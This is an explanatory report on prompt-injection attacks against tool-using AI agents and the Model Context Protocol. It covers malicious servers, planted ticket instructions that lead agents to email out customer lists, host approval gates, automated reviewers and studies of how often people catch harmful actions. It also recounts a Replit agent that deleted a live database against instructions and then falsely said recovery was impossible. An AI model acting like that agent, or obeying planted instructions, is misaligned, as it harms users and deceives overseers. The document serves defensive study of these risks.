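Dziemian argues that even a 0.5% success rate is dangerous because a deployed agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. Most of those inputs contain no attack, so the danger depends on how many do. But attackers can easily copy planted text. In Anthropic's example, an attacker sends one email to a thousand inboxes, each with an agent that summarises the messages. The attacker could expect to hijack one agent at a success rate of 0.1%, and five at 0.5%.

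## Why check the agent's actions rather than rely on the server's safeguards?

Some attacks succeed even against the most resistant models, so something outside the model has to prevent the harm. That could be the tool server, which sends the planted text, or the host, which executes the agent's actions. The argument for the host rests on four claims:

1. The server may itself be the attacker.
2. An honest server can't vouch for text that other people wrote.
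3. No server sees both the user's request and the other tools the agent can use.
4. Most harm requires an action, and the host can refuse to execute it.

The claims about servers hold up well. The claim about actions is broadly right, but some kinds of harm never reach an approval gate.

### The server may be the attacker

The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to sanitise their output. An attacker who runs a server can ignore that requirement, and the host cannot check whether the server filtered anything. The same problem affects annotations, which are a server's optional hints about how a tool behaves, such as whether it only reads data. The specification therefore requires clients to distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server.

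Users often have little basis for that trust. Maloyan and Namiot found that 73% of the 127 MCP server installation guides they examined told readers to run code directly from a GitHub address without checking its integrity. This shows how easily a malicious server could reach someone's machine, though not how many servers are malicious.

A malicious server is also a problem for approval gates. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a server running on the user's machine may have direct access to the system. A malicious one could read files and send them elsewhere without the agent proposing any action, much as the altered Postmark server copied emails. With such a server, the decision to install it and the limits on its access matter more than any check on the agent.

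### An honest server can't vouch for text it relays

The furniture shop's ticket server can accurately report that a ticket arrived through the public contact form, but it can't certify that the ticket is safe for an agent to act on. It also can't remove every instruction, because customers' tickets are full of legitimate ones, such as a request for a copy of an invoice. Whether an instruction is harmful depends on who wrote it and what the agent is supposed to be doing.

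Song and colleagues found that detectors perform poorly when given only the text. They tested several on 377 tool descriptions with planted instructions and 126 clean ones. PromptArmor missed 60.7% of the planted instructions. Asking the small model Qwen3-8B to look for injections caught them all but wrongly flagged 91.3% of the clean descriptions. Results might differ for tool responses, and stronger models would probably do better. Anthropic's probes, for example, stopped most of the attacks that had succeeded against Opus 5. But those probes belong to the defender, so a malicious server can't switch them off.

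The US National Security Agency (NSA) recommends filtering on the receiving side too. Its *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) advises organisations never to trust a tool's output implicitly, even if they have vetted the tool, and to inspect each output before passing it on. It adds that security proxies designed for MCP are still limited and should be used with caution.

### No server sees the whole task

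Because MCP hides the conversation from servers, a server can't check whether a call fits the user's request. A query for the full customer list looks the same whether the manager is preparing a mailing or an attacker has hijacked her agent. The query is dangerous because the agent also has an email tool, which the database server can't detect.

In a March post about annotations, the protocol's maintainers warn that reviewing proposed annotations one at a time can hide how they interact, and that these interactions determine how risky a tool is in a given session (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

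An honest server can still check the calls it receives. Since the July 2026 revision, a server can respond to a call by asking for more input, such as the user's confirmation, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. In the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the database company Supabase says it plans to use this to have users confirm the cost of a new project or approve a query that would delete data.

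The server's safeguards work best when the danger is obvious from the call itself. The shop's email server could require approval for every message to an outside address, but it wouldn't have the manager's original request, which was only for a summary.

### Most harm needs an action that the host executes

A planted instruction on its own only adds text to the model's context. For the customer list to leave the shop, the agent has to propose an email and the host has to send it. The host can refuse regardless of how the instruction arrived or how well the attacker disguised it.

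A check on actions therefore needs to determine whether this email, with these contents, should go to this address given what the user asked for. It doesn't need to recognise planted text, which neither models nor filters can do reliably. Deciding whether the email should be sent can still be hard, because users' requests are often vague, but the host, unlike any server, at least has the information to decide.

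The GitHub, Azure DevOps and Sentry attacks and Microsoft's finance scenario all depended on the agent taking an action. This may partly reflect what security researchers look for, since a published secret is easier to demonstrate than a slightly biased answer.

### What server-side safeguards achieve

Safeguards on servers and in the protocol prevent some attacks. The table applies five of these safeguards to the furniture shop, where an outsider planted an instruction in a support ticket.

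| Safeguard | What it can prevent | Effect on the planted ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and authorisation | Strangers using a server, or one server misusing access meant for another | None. The real ticket server answers the manager's real agent. |
| Signed messages | Someone altering or replaying a response on its way to the host | None. The signature is valid because the server did send the ticket. |
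| Vetting before installation | People installing a server with malicious code or descriptions | None. The ticket server is honest and would pass. |
| Filtering of output | Planted instructions that the filter recognises | May remove the instruction, but could miss one that reads like an ordinary ticket. |
| Narrow permissions | Access to data and tools the task doesn't need | Stops the theft if the agent can't read the customer list. |

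Authentication has received the most attention. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, traces its development from the 2024 launch, when the protocol had no authorisation framework. The March 2025 revision added one based on OAuth 2.1, a standard for giving one application limited access to another. From June 2025, a client had to name the service it wanted an access token for, so that a malicious server couldn't obtain tokens meant for a different service. These rules deal with serious weaknesses, but they establish only which parties are communicating. In the shop, the danger comes from the stranger who wrote the ticket, and the agent can't learn that person's intentions by checking the server's identity.

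Signatures have the same limitation. The NSA recommends adding them to MCP messages, with expiry times, because the protocol itself can't verify that a message is intact. A signed response proves that the ticket server sent exactly those words. If the host treated that proof as a reason to trust the words, the attacker would benefit from the server's good reputation.

Vetting works better when the reviewer can compare a tool's description with its code. Song and colleagues had a model summarise what the code did, then look for anything in the description that the code didn't support. Their best version classified 93.8% of the 503 tools correctly. It missed about 4% of the poisoned descriptions and wrongly flagged about one clean description in eight. The method requires source code, which the operator of a remote server may not share, and it does not examine the tool's responses. The NSA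 notes that a server can also change after it passes vetting, often without the user's approval.

Narrow permissions can work even when nobody detects the attack. NSA criticises the GitHub server's blanket access to a user's public and private repositories. If the agent in Invariant Labs' demonstration had been able to read only the public repository, it would have had no private data to leak. This protection fails when the user's task requires both private data and a way to send information out.

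### How much the protocol's design matters

In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot tried to measure how much MCP itself contributes to the problem. They ran 847 attack scenarios on agents that used the same tools through MCP servers and through direct function calls, with the same attack text in both conditions. They then repeated the tests with AttestMCP, their proposed extension to the protocol. The table shows the attack success rates.

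| Attack | Direct calls | MCP | MCP with AttestMCP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Planted text in a retrieved resource | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| One server's response misusing another server's tools | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

Sampling is an MCP feature that lets a server send the host a prompt to run on the model. Maloyan and Namiot found that a malicious server could present its prompt as if the user had written it, and that none of the three host applications they examined showed users the difference.

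Overall, attacks succeeded twice as often through MCP as through direct calls. Maloyan and Namiot blame the protocol's design, including the lack of isolation between servers, but an agent that calls functions directly also reads all their results in one context. The experiment doesn't separate the possible causes, and it used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the 2024 version of the protocol. The success rate rose from 47.8% with one connected server to 78.3% with five, one of them malicious, as one would expect if each additional server gives a hijacked agent more tools to misuse.

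AttestMCP gives each server a certificate stating what it may do, and authenticates every message. It also labels sampling requests with the server they came from and requires the user's permission before data passes from one server to another. The permission requirement probably accounts for much of the benefit in cross-server attacks. In a separate comparison, Maloyan and Namiot measured how different levels of isolation affected attacks and ordinary work:

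| Data passing between servers | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Allowed freely | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed with the user's permission | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Blocked | 8.7% | 61.8% |

AttestMCP is supposed to ask for permission by default, yet cross-server attacks succeeded against it 8.7% of the time, the same rate as when all cross-server transfers are blocked. Maloyan and Namiot don't explain this discrepancy. If the main evaluation did block transfers, the improvement had a serious drawback, because agents under that setting failed to complete more than a third of their tasks.

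The proposed protocol fix relies partly on checking actions, because its requests for the user's permission are effectively approval gates. Its results assume that users review every request carefully, but Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that users may click "Allow" out of habit. Enforcement outside the model still seems to matter. When the researchers merely instructed the model not to pass data between servers without confirmation, the success rate of cross-server attacks fell only from 61.3% to 47.2%.

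AttestMCP does not protect against a properly certified server that sends malicious content, and the researchers did not test it against attackers trying to bypass it. They attribute most of the remaining 12.4% to text planted in material the agent had a legitimate reason to retrieve, and say no change to the protocol can solve this.

### What the July 2026 specification asks of hosts

The overview prepared for the July revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification treats user consent as a principle rather than a formal requirement. It says "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool," but the same page gives words such as "must" their formal meaning only when they are in capitals, and this one is not. The overview also acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and leaves the design of consent screens and access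 controls to application developers.

The Model Context Protocol specification's detailed rules for tools are recommendations, marked by the capitalised SHOULD. Under them, a human should be able to deny tool calls, and clients should ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, show a tool's inputs before calling the server, and keep a log. The specification doesn't define a sensitive operation.

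The rules on untrusted output are less detailed. Servers MUST sanitise what they return, and clients SHOULD validate it before passing it to the model, but the rules for tools don't explain how to make text safe. The only check they describe in detail compares a structured response with a schema. For a support ticket, that could confirm that the response contains a name, a date and a message in the right format, but the attacker's message would still pass. The optional labels on a response cover its intended audience, its priority and when it last changed, but not whether to trust it.

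The July revision did little to change this. Most of the changes in the official list (Model Context Protocol, 2026) affect how clients and servers communicate. For example, the revision removes sessions, which had linked a series of requests. Its security changes tighten authorisation. It also deprecates sampling, the feature with the highest attack success rate in Maloyan and Namiot's tests, although sampling will keep working for at least twelve months. None of the listed changes addresses whether the content of a tool response is safe.

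SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the revision as moving critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators. One example is the handle, an identifier that a server can now give the model to keep track of something, such as a shopping basket, between calls. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that because handles are in the conversation, a planted instruction could expose one to an attacker.

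The specification advises servers with authentication to check the caller's permission every time they receive a handle. A stolen handle would then be useless by itself. But this advice is not binding, and a server without authentication can check only the handle.

### Harm that never reaches a gate

A hijacked agent can mislead its user without making a harmful tool call. Suppose the agent fetches the tickets, as the manager asked, but the planted ticket causes it to omit every complaint about a collapsing chair from its summary. The gate has no harmful call to block, and the manager keeps selling the chair. The main tests of attack success counted harmful actions or proposed tool calls, so their rates exclude cases where an agent only misinforms someone.

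If a host asks for approval only before an agent changes something or sends a message, harmful reads can still get through. Opening a web page looks like a read, but the address the agent requests can contain private data, which the page's owner then receives. The host could also require approval for every read, but that would interrupt the user far more often.

Other attacks influence a choice that the user has left to the agent. If someone asks an agent to buy office chairs from a reputable supplier, a planted review might lead it to choose the attacker's shop. The purchase is within the agent's authority, and the price may be reasonable. To catch the attack, a reviewer would have to judge whether the agent chose well, which is much more work than checking whether it was allowed to buy chairs.

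Finally, the harmful action may happen in a different system. NSA warns that one agent's output can contain hidden instructions that another agent later treats as commands. The furniture shop's agent might save its summary, with the planted instruction still inside, to a folder that the accounts department's agent reads. The first host's gate would check only the saving of a routine file. Checking any payment that followed would be left to the second host, which may not have a gate.

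## How does an approval gate work, and which kinds are in use?

In the furniture shop, an approval gate would have to block the email that sends the customer list to the attacker but let the agent fetch and summarise tickets. Products implement approval gates in several ways, and in 2026 some began to use a model to make the approval decision.

### One call through a gate

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe an open-source gate closely enough to follow a single call through it. Aegis consists of a small library inside the agent's program and a gateway, a separate service that makes the decisions. If the shop used it, the attacker's email would go through these steps:

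1. The library intercepts the proposed email and sends the tool's name and inputs to the gateway. The agent pauses until an answer comes back.
2. The gateway extracts all the text from the inputs, including text nested inside other fields. If there is too much to unpack, it treats the call as suspicious.
3. The gateway compares the text with 22 patterns for known dangers, such as requests for password files or the presence of personal data. The content of the inputs counts for more than the tool's name, which makes it harder to disguise a dangerous call by relabelling it.
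4. The gateway checks the call against the organisation's own policies. It refuses calls that violate a policy, allows those it rates as low or medium risk, and holds the rest for a person.
5. If the gateway holds the email, a reviewer sees the tool's name, the full inputs and the reasons for concern, and chooses to allow or block it. The library checks for an answer every two seconds, for up to five minutes.
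6. Aegis signs a record of the decision and links it to the previous record, so that anyone who later alters an entry breaks the chain.
7. If the reviewer allowed the email, the host sends it. Otherwise the agent receives the refusal and can tell the user.

In tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call. It also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries that resembled a known attack.

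The perfect score is weak evidence about new attacks, because the set was fixed and Yuan and colleagues drew all 48 from techniques that researchers had already documented. Only two of the 48 involved sending data out, which is the danger in the shop. A customer list might trigger the pattern for personal data, but so might an ordinary email to a customer, and none of the patterns compares a call with what the manager asked for. The attack test measured only the automatic steps, not how well a reviewer would do at step 5.

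Aegis can't stop a call that bypasses its library, or a server that acts by itself, as in the Postmark case.

### Binding an approval to one action

Suppose the manager approves an email to a customer about a broken chair. If the host records this as permission to send any email, a hijacked agent can use it to send the customer list to the attacker. Software security research has shown that a system can execute a different action from the one a person approved. The host therefore has to tie each approval to the exact action the person saw.

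UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides for programmers, describes an approval gate for a program that publishes a make-up quiz. The approver sees which student will take the quiz, when it opens and closes, and which version of the questions it uses. The program then computes a digest, a short code that changes if any of those details change. It stores the digest with the approver's identity, an expiry time 15 minutes away and a single-use number.

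Just before publishing, the program computes the digest again and compares it with the earlier one. It also checks that the circumstances haven't changed, for example that the student hasn't already attempted the quiz. If anything has changed, the program stops and prepares a new request.

The exact inputs matter because changing an email's recipient can turn a routine message into a leak. The target matters because a command that is harmless on a test database may be disastrous on a live one. The time limit matters because an approval may no longer make sense three hours later. The single-use number prevents an agent from using one approval to repeat an action.

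The slides also warn programmers never to treat a reviewer's absence as permission. This is a problem for scheduled jobs, which run when nobody is there to ask. Claude Code has a mode for such jobs that refuses any action it would otherwise have asked about.

OpenAI applies a similar restriction in Codex. The user can override a refusal by Codex's automated reviewer, but according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the override covers only one retry of that exact action in the same context. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again.

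Binding can't correct a bad decision. If the manager approves the attacker's email without reading it, even a well-built gate will let that email through.

A host also needs a record of what happened afterwards. UT Austin's slides describe a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from Replit erased a live database with records on about 1,200 executives. The user had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes, but it still had working credentials, and no person saw the exact command before it ran. The agent then falsely reported that recovery was impossible. UT Austin therefore advises checking the affected system directly instead of relying on the agent's account.

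### The kinds in use

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen had scope limits, which restrict the files, tools or networks an agent can reach. Fifteen could ask a person for approval while the agent worked, and 14 supported written policies. The average product had about two of these three controls.

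The survey relied mainly on public documentation and recorded whether a product had a given mechanism. It doesn't show how many people used it.

The most familiar kind of gate requires a person to approve each action. Claude Code's manual mode asks before most commands, and the agent Manus asked before each terminal command. The simplest prompts offer only "allow" and "deny", while the developer toolkit LangChain also lets the person edit the action's inputs before approving it.

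Approval prompts vary widely in how much they show the user. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT Actions and Manus asked for permission with almost no context by default. Claude Code showed the raw command, which helps only users who can understand it. Some products showed proposed file changes line by line, but most prompts covered single commands and gave much less information.

A standing allow rule lets a user approve a whole class of future actions, often by clicking "always allow". According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed anything written in a language such as Python, which in practice is close to allowing everything. Users don't get to review the actions a rule covers, so if the manager had clicked "always allow" for email, she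 would never have seen the attacker's message.

Scope limits work without a decision about each action. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex runs commands within file and network limits that the user controls. A host can also use the limits to decide when to ask for approval. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows connections to expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones (*Running Codex safely*). Wang and colleagues report that Anthropic cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84% by automatically approving actions inside a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine.

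This is safe only if the sandbox is narrow enough. Wang and colleagues attribute the Replit incident to limits that let the agent write to live systems during development work. They also found that most products made it easy to widen an agent's access during a session but offered little help in narrowing it again.

Some products ask the user to approve a plan. The coding agent Devin presents one before it starts and later asks for a review of the finished code. In the furniture shop, the plan would be to fetch the tickets and summarise them, and the manager could reasonably approve it. The agent would read the planted ticket only after she had approved the plan, so her approval would stop the attacker's email only if the host refused calls outside the plan. If an agent reads its material before writing the plan, as Claude Code can, planted text could influence the plan itself.

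People seem to consider plans more carefully than single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the difference may arise because people reject plans they consider safe but don't like.

The host's software can enforce some written policies, such as a ban on a particular tool, whatever the model outputs. Claude Code and Cursor also let users write instructions in ordinary language in a file that the agent reads. Wang and colleagues point out that the agent itself enforces these instructions, so an attacker who hijacks the agent may also get it to ignore them.

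### How five commercial agents applied their settings

A product can offer approval prompts and still act without asking. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in late May and early June 2026. For agents with permission settings, the researchers granted access to a test Gmail account or a local folder, assigned small tasks under each setting, and then tried to revoke the access.

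The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking even when the permission was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log of the MCP call listed the action as requiring no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unsent draft does little harm, but users could not make Claude ask before creating one and could only block the tool or allow it entirely.

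A warning in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, suggested that permission to delete files would end with the task. When researchers reopened the old task, it still had the permission, and they found no way to revoke it within the application.

OpenAI's products handled approval very differently. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission and did not let users approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking for approval. Codex had a clearly labelled automated reviewer that was off by default, but users who switched it on had to use it for every tool in the session.

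Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents often make users choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that they can barely observe or control. They could not inspect the products' code, and both companies update their agents often, so some of the faults they found may no longer exist. The tests still show why a list of features, such as the one behind the April survey, can't establish that a gate works as its label suggests.

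### The change of defaults in 2026

Wang and colleagues found no product that relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe, and they took this as evidence that agents need human participation. Developers were already moving towards automated review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) described a model-based reviewer in March, when Claude Code still asked users for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) announced OpenAI's equivalent in April. This reviewer replaces the user's approval when Codex tries to act outside its sandbox.

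Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. An update on 25 September extended this to every plan, according to timwei's blog post *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (2026). Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* confirms that by December auto mode was the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and Visual Studio Code. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, with enterprise customers to follow after notice.

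Other vendors have added automated review without making it the default. GitHub (2026) released it for all users of its Copilot coding agent on 26 October. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) announced a version for Amazon's coding agent on 10 November.

| Product | Automated review by default? | When the reviewer does not approve |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Yes, since August on some plans and September on all | Blocks the action. Returns to human approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. |
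| Codex | No, when tested in June | Refuses the action. The user can allow one retry. |
| GitHub Copilot | No, but an administrator can make it the default | Asks the user. |
| Kiro | No | Blocks actions it judges unsafe and asks the user about unclear ones. |

For Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, the April survey recorded a restricted default mode that asked before every action.

Vendors justify the change partly by how rarely people refuse. Users approved 97% of permission requests in Claude Code and 97.1% in a week of Kiro's command-line sessions. They also started 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions and 13.4% of the Kiro sessions with approvals turned off. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. But in an experiment Anthropic ran, its reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

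Fixed rules are still used alongside automated review. Kiro applies a user's allow, ask and deny rules first and sends only the remaining actions to the model. Claude Code works similarly, although its auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. Deny rules apply in all six of Claude Code's permission modes, including the one that skips approvals. No mode automatically approves an MCP tool marked as requiring user interaction, so a company could, for example, require a person to approve payments.

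Under automated review, people make far fewer decisions. During one week of use inside Amazon, rules handled about 70% of Kiro's actions and a model reviewed the other 30%. The model referred about 2% of those to a person, or roughly 0.6% of all actions. Before the change, Kiro's command-line version had asked users to approve about 15.8% of tool calls, though that figure comes from a different set of sessions. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their customers depend on.

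## How often do people catch a harmful action at the gate?

In the largest controlled experiment on approval prompts, people refused about one in seven dangerous commands. In a browser game about the same decision, players caught about two in three threats. Both results are from 2026 and involve coding agents, so much of the difference probably comes from how the tests worked. Neither test measured people approving actions in their own work, which is what a company choosing a gate would want to know about.

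### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic published the experiment in August 2026, alongside the change of default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, and knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered.

Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything harmful. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated reviewer.

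The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. The remaining cells of the table follow by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
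| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both the tester and the reviewer, the pair would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The testers would have added little because they refused only 5% of the commands that the reviewer allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

With a sample this large, chance alone would move the human figure by only about two percentage points either way. The design raises bigger doubts, partly because the article gives no false-positive rate for the testers or the reviewer, so the 89% might partly reflect needless refusals. At Gusto, a company that uses the reviewer, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a refusal, so it doesn't seem to refuse indiscriminately in practice. But Anthropic built the reviewer to block destructive and irreversible actions, so it presumably handles "clearly dangerous" commands best.

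It is also unclear how much technical knowledge the testers had. The article calls them professional testers, while the caption of Anthropic's chart calls them developers. Someone who rarely uses a command line might not recognise a dangerous command even after reading it carefully.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. Tiredness or habit could explain the decline, but so could a difference between the groups, since people who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or how it chose when to make the swap.

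### A one-minute browser game

In the ScaleX game, a player acts as the human reviewer for a coding agent and has 60 seconds to approve or deny its commands. Some are routine, while others would delete files or send passwords to a stranger. The results, in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, cover more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. The average player missed about a third of the threats. How often players missed one depended on what the command did:

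| Type of threat | Example | Miss rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Obvious destruction | Deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Contacting an unknown service | 33.4% |
| Reaching outside the project | Reading stored cloud passwords | 35.0% |

Players were best at spotting commands that looked destructive, but attackers often gain more from a hijacked agent that quietly copies data. The threats in the bottom two rows, which include password theft, got through about three times as often as the obvious ones.

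The commands that were hardest to catch ran a script stored in the project under an ordinary name. Such a command looks the same whether the script measures the size of a program or sends data to an attacker. Players approved the most-missed one 64.7% of the time, even though the game displayed the script's suspicious contents in the agent's history, just above the prompt. They missed the three commands of this kind 52.5% of the time overall, compared with 28.4% for the other threats that sent data out or ran outside code.

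Players also refused many harmless commands. They blocked a routine deletion of old build files 45% of the time, and a change that pointed a package manager at a company's internal server 59% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved every command.

Some commands had no clear right answer. Players approved reading a shell configuration file 45.9% of the time. Reading that file would expose passwords on some developers' machines and nothing of interest on others, and the game gave players no way to tell which kind of machine they were protecting.

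The large number of runs doesn't make the sample representative. Many players came from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and anyone who played twice had seen some of the threats before. The original post, scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, mentions that a few people submitted forged scores, including one for reviewing 465 commands in a minute. The developer describes the project as a game rather than an academic study and considers the comparisons between types of threat more useful than the overall rate.

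### Noticing a hijacked agent in HAT-Lab

A gate works only if a person becomes suspicious before the action takes effect. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people became suspicious at all. The researchers built HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace with email, documents and code, and recruited 303 people through the research platform Prolific. Each participant spent about 40 minutes working with an agent on three of nine tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate or replying to emails.

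All nine tasks contained an attack. In trial runs with GPT-4o, the model used in the study, the attacks succeeded 98.9% of the time, so nearly every participant worked with a compromised agent. Afterwards the researchers asked participants neutral questions, such as whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. They counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

Li and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of three warnings:

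| Warning | Noticed something |
|---|---:|
| One disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every response | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task when output looked suspicious | 25.0% |
| All participants | 14.1% |

The 8.6% in the paper's abstract is therefore the result for the weakest warning, the disclaimer. Only 2.7% of people, apparently in the same group, correctly described the attack, compared with 17.2% in the group with interrupting alerts.

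These figures appear to be shares of tasks, although Li and colleagues describe them as shares of participants. According to the results, the disclaimer group had 183 people. At three tasks each, that makes 549 tasks, and 47 of 549 is 8.6%. Other percentages in the paper fit this reading. Li and colleagues also count 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having perceived an attack, presumably in at least one of their three tasks. The group sizes are inconsistent too. The description of the method has three nearly equal groups, but the results have one group of 183 and two of 60. The overall figure of 14.1% matches the unequal groups.

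A rate per task is more useful for judging a gate, since a gate has to stop each attack separately. But HAT-Lab had no tasks with an honest agent, and some people would probably report something odd in any agent's work, so even 8.6% may overstate the share of attacks people detected.

### The results side by side

Two smaller experiments also asked people to approve an agent's actions. Yan's participants blocked 59.6% of overreach when they decided on every action. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers refused 45.0% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt.

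| Study | What people were doing | How common the danger was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Anthropic | Coding, with prompts to answer along the way | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| scalex.dev | Judging commands against the clock | About 34% of commands | About 66% |
| Li and colleagues | Office and professional tasks, with no prompts to approve | Every task | 8.6% to 25.0% noticed |
| Yan | Judging each action in a simulated day | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
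| Hossain and colleagues | Judging an agent's requests | Half of requests | 45.0% |

In these studies, participants caught between 45% and 66% of harmful actions when judging the agent was their main job. When they had other work to do, as people using an agent at work normally do, they caught or noticed at most 25%, and usually much less.

### Why the rates differ

Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. People's expectations are probably among the most important. The game warned its players about threats and scored them on finding those threats, whereas Anthropic's testers thought they were in a coding study, and Li and colleagues deliberately encouraged participants to concentrate on their tasks. One HAT-Lab participant reported being too focused on solving problems to notice any risk alerts.

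People also search less hard for a danger, and are less willing to report it, when it rarely appears. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on airport security, people searching X-ray images of baggage detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. They also raise fewer false alarms and decide more quickly that a bag is safe.

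A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose each action gives the reviewer some level of suspicion. For harmless actions the level varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and for harmful actions it varies around $d$ with the same spread. The reviewer refuses anything above a threshold $t$. If a fraction $p$ of actions are harmful, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes is

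$$t = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

A reviewer with $d = 2$ can tell harmful actions from harmless ones fairly well. If a third of actions are harmful, the best threshold is about 1.35, and the reviewer catches 74% of the harmful actions while refusing 9% of the harmless ones. If one action in 50 is harmful, the best threshold rises to about 2.95, and the same reviewer, with the same ability to tell the two apart, catches 17% of the harmful actions and refuses 0.2% of the harmless ones.

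These numbers are only an illustration, and the model treats a missed attack as no worse than a needless refusal. Someone protecting a customer list should choose a lower threshold for refusing. But the pattern resembles the human data. Players in the game, who met a threat in every third command, refused some harmless commands about half the time, while Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission requests. A catch rate from a test full of attacks may therefore be a poor guide to how a company's staff will respond to the first attack in six months.

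The frequency of harmful actions doesn't fully explain how often people catch them, though. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, yet people caught a smaller share of them than in the game, where about a third of the commands were threats. The harmful actions differed between the two, and some were harder to recognise.

The game's results show how much visibility matters, since the same players faced every type of threat under the same time limit. Experiments on checking an agent's finished work point in a similar direction. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, visible failures, or silent defects. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, and some found evidence of the defect but misread it.

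The interrupting alert in HAT-Lab also helped much more when people could easily check the problem. With the alert, the rate of noticing rose from 9.8% to 50% for web searches and from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters. It rose only from 9.3% to 15% for email, where participants would have had to work out what the agent had sent and deleted. Li and colleagues conclude that an alert has to interrupt people and give them something they can easily verify.

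People can still miss harmful actions when they watch an agent's screen in real time. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, had people supervise an agent on web pages with manipulative designs, such as boxes already ticked to share personal data. Supervision helped people and agents avoid more of the manipulation, but some of the designs still worked. It also narrowed the supervisors' attention and added to their mental load.

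Technical knowledge may help less than one would expect. In HAT-Lab's disclaimer group, participants with advanced technical expertise noticed 6.8% of attacks (about 14 of 207 tasks), and the others noticed 9.6% (about 33 of 342). The experts had no visible advantage, but the difference between the groups could easily be chance. It is therefore thin evidence for what Li and colleagues call an "expert's paradox". They suggest that experts check the quality of an agent's output but trust the way the agent produced it. In the game, by contrast, recognising a threat often depended on knowing what a command did, and the game's audience probably included many programmers.

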